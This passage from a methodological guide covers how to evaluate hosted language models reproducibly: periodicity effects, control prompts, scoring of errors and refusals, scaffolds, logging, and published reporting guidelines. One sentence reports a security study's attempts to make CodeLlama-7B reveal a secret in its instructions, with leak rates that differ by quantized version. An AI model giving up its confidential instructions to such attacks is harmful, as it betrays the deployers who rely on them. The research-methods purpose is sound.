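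It is unclear how large such daily shifts usually are. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no long-term trend, but attribute about 20% of the variation between time points to daily and weekly rhythms, with a swing equal to 14% of the scoring scale. They suggest server load may be the reason.

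The evidence that these rhythms are real is weak. Tschisgale and Wulff tested 88 frequencies at the 5% level and found six peaks, when chance alone would produce about four. The published figures also imply that their averages of ten answers had a standard deviation of about 8.3 points, and averages of ten independent answers from an unchanging model would have one of 8.2. Tschisgale and Wulff's advice to spread data collection evenly over a full week is still sensible, because it also limits the damage from a temporary fault.

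**Control prompts.** The script can mix a fixed set of prompts into every day's requests and compare the results across days. Prompts that the model gets right about half the time are the most sensitive to change, but a small set of them still detects only large changes. With 40 prompts asked five times a day, the control score has to move by about ten points between two days to be significant. Detecting a two-point change would take about 4,800 answers a day. Controls can therefore reveal a collapse but can't rule out a shift as small as the gap between A and B. They also can't show that the right model was answering, which requires an identity test.

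*A Calibrated Instrument* adapts a method with three further checks. The first is a null test, which runs the whole analysis on two samples from the same model. At the 5% level, it should find a difference only about one time in 20. The second is a positive control, a comparison with a known difference that the analysis should detect. The third is for researchers who want to claim that nothing changed. They decide in advance how large a change in either direction would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within those limits. If the limit is two points, single runs of the example model can't pass, because the interval extends 2.8 points either side of the estimate. Ten runs on each occasion reduce that to 0.9.

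### Errors and refusals

Researchers should write down how they will treat each kind of failure before they see any scores, and apply the same rules to every model. For a comparison of A and B, these would be reasonable:

- Retry timeouts, overloads and rate-limit errors later, and log every attempt.
- Count refusals as failures in the main score, and report how many there were so that readers can work out the bounds on the unblocked score.
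- If answers hit the length limit, raise it and rerun the affected questions for both models.
- Never retry an answer because the marking script can't read it. If B gets a second attempt at 20 unreadable answers and 12 of them turn out right, its score rises by 2.4 points.

How a study should score server errors depends on what it is measuring. Epoch AI marked persistent errors wrong when it compared providers, because it wanted to measure reliability too. For the model scores on its website, it normally retries until no errors remain. Evaluators can't always do that. When OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, infrastructure failures meant it ran only 477 of the 500 problems. A model's score on the full set could vary by 4.6 percentage points, depending on how many of the 23 missing problems it would have solved.

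### Settings and prompts

The researcher should name one main configuration in advance and report the others as checks. With five independent configurations and no real difference between the models, there is a 23% chance that at least one shows a significant gap. If a model doesn't accept a temperature setting, the researcher can vary the reasoning effort or the wording of the prompt.

For agents, the most important setting may be the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A researcher who can afford only one extra test of an agent should probably try a second scaffold rather than a second temperature.

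### Repeating the result on downloadable weights

If a study also tests a model that anyone can download, other researchers can still run that model after the hosted one is retired. And if a new prompt improves the results of both models, the provider's hidden instructions are less likely to be the cause.

However, the local result can't replace the hosted one. König and colleagues classify training small models to learn about large ones as a threat to external validity, and the same problem arises here. If the prompt helps the hosted model but not the local one, the cause might be the provider's software or a difference between the models. And if the claim is that A beats B, there may be no open model on which to repeat the comparison.

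A local model also needs an exact description. In *Chasing Shadows*, a 2026 study of pitfalls in security research, Evertz, Risse and colleagues tried to make CodeLlama-7B reveal a secret in its instructions. One 4-bit version revealed it in 15% of the attacks and another, from a different source, in 58%. The uncompressed versions from the two sources had similar rates, 18% and 19%. A paper that reports only "CodeLlama-7B, 4-bit" would leave out the source of the 4-bit version, which mattered most here.

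### What to record for every request

| Record | What it can show later |
|---|---|
| The complete request as sent, including default values | Whether the script left out a setting |
| The time sent and received, with the time zone | Whether an outage or a known fault overlapped with the run |
| The model name requested and the one returned | A fallback, or an alias that moved |
| The host, gateway, account and service tier | Which company's software and terms applied |
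| The provider's request identifier | Which request the provider should look up in its logs |
| The stop reason and any refusal category | Whether a low score reflects wrong answers or blocked ones |
| Input, cached, reasoning and output tokens | Added text, lost text or an unexpected session history |
| The full response before any processing | Whether a different marking script would change the score |
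| Every failed attempt and retry | How selective the final set of answers is |
| The run number, position and session | Effects of order or of earlier questions |
| The grader's version, settings and verdict | Whether the grader changed |

The script has to save all this as it runs, because much of it can't be recovered afterwards. For agents, it also has to save a record of every tool call. The paper can be much shorter, with the dates, model IDs, hosts, main settings, numbers of questions and runs, and counts of each kind of failure.

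Leaving out the model's version can hide a large difference in results. Evertz and colleagues repeated a hate-speech detection study that had reported using GPT-4 without specifying the version. One GPT-4 snapshot caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%. The second applied a narrower definition of hate, so it also raised fewer false alarms. Someone who failed to reproduce the original result with that snapshot might wrongly blame the method.

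### Published guidelines

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025, last revised June 2026) gives the more detailed guidance. It requires researchers to report the exact model version, the dates and every parameter they set, and to publish their prompts unless confidentiality prevents it. It recommends that they also report default values, share full logs, repeat experiments, justify the number of repeats and include an open model. One way to justify that number is to use the variance formula and add runs until $W/k$ is small compared with $B$ or, for a comparison, until $(W_A+W_B)/k$ is small compared with $D$.

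In a security-focused study by Evertz and colleagues, fifteen researchers checked 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers' authors had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found.

| Pitfall | Share of papers affected | Share of those cases discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the model | 86% (73.6% fully, 12.5% partly) | 0% |
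| Test data in the training data, or likely to be | 65% | 21% |
| Conclusions stretched to untested models | 47% | 15% |
| Inputs cut to fit the model | 33% | 42% |
| One fixed or inadequate prompt | 32% | 22% |

These figures show how common the pitfalls are, not how many papers reached wrong conclusions. In more than half of the data-leakage cases, the reviewers judged leakage likely but had no direct evidence of it. When Evertz and colleagues tested seven models on a popular set of software flaws, none could complete any of 100 commit messages or 100 functions from it. The judgements also involved some discretion, since agreement between reviewers averaged 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The figure for unidentified models is more reliable, because it is easy to check whether a paper gives a version number.

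A study by Angermeir and colleagues, cited by Baltes and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. Of 85 software engineering papers centred on language models, 18 used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 sets of materials were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

Both sets of guidelines recommend reporting exact versions, dates, settings and prompts. Baltes and colleagues give more advice on statistics and repeats, while Evertz and colleagues place more emphasis on compression levels and on limiting claims to the models tested. The main recommendations in both papers omit alternating the models and deciding in advance how to score refusals. Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting the system fingerprint, which OpenAI has since deprecated. They also recommend sharing full logs, which conflicts with keeping test questions secret,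 so researchers who use secret tests may have to publish the logs without the questions and answers.

### Should scientists use closed models at all?

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or explaining their behaviour, for three reasons. A past result may not apply to the current version. Outsiders cannot tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the software around it. Text output alone also leaves out information that many research questions need, such as the full set of probabilities. They reject the defence that closed models perform best, because the evidence for it comes from comparisons they consider unreliable.

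Threats to validity matter less in some studies of hosted models. One success is enough to prove that a system can do something. If a closed model produces a mathematical proof, others can check the proof without knowing anything about the model. Researchers can also study how a product affects its users or what harm it causes, since hundreds of millions of people use the product as it is.

Baltes and colleagues are more accepting, telling reviewers that evaluating an opaque artefact "is a valid scientific contribution", though the contribution is weaker the less others can inspect the artefact. A hospital choosing between two hosted models, for example, needs to know how those services perform with their filters and hidden instructions in place. A study of open models wouldn't provide that information, however reproducible it was.

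The two positions are closer than they sound. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could evaluate and compare closed models as complete products if the version stayed fixed and the researchers didn't try to explain the results. Anthropic now partly meets the first condition, since it fixes the weights but not the software around them. The remaining disagreement is largely over whether a result about a service during one week is worth having. It often is, just as an opinion poll is useful even though it describes one population at one time. But a study of how language models in general reason gains little from using a closed model if an open one would do.

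The case against closed models is stronger when the model is a measuring instrument, such as a grader. Baltes and colleagues say researchers must fully disclose their instruments even when they can't disclose the object of study. Taken literally, this would rule out closed models as graders, but elsewhere their guidelines only recommend comparing them with open ones. The stricter rule seems better for any measurement that others will want to repeat for years. The closure of Perspective API, which many toxicity studies relied on, shows that a closed instrument can become unavailable.

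The two groups also give reviewers different advice. Michaelov and colleagues consider it grounds for rejection if authors use a closed model without justifying their conclusions and addressing these threats. Baltes and colleagues would usually ask for a minor revision when details about the model are missing. A minor revision is fair if the authors recorded the details but left them out of the paper. If they never recorded which model answered, they can't supply that information in a revision and may have to run the study again.
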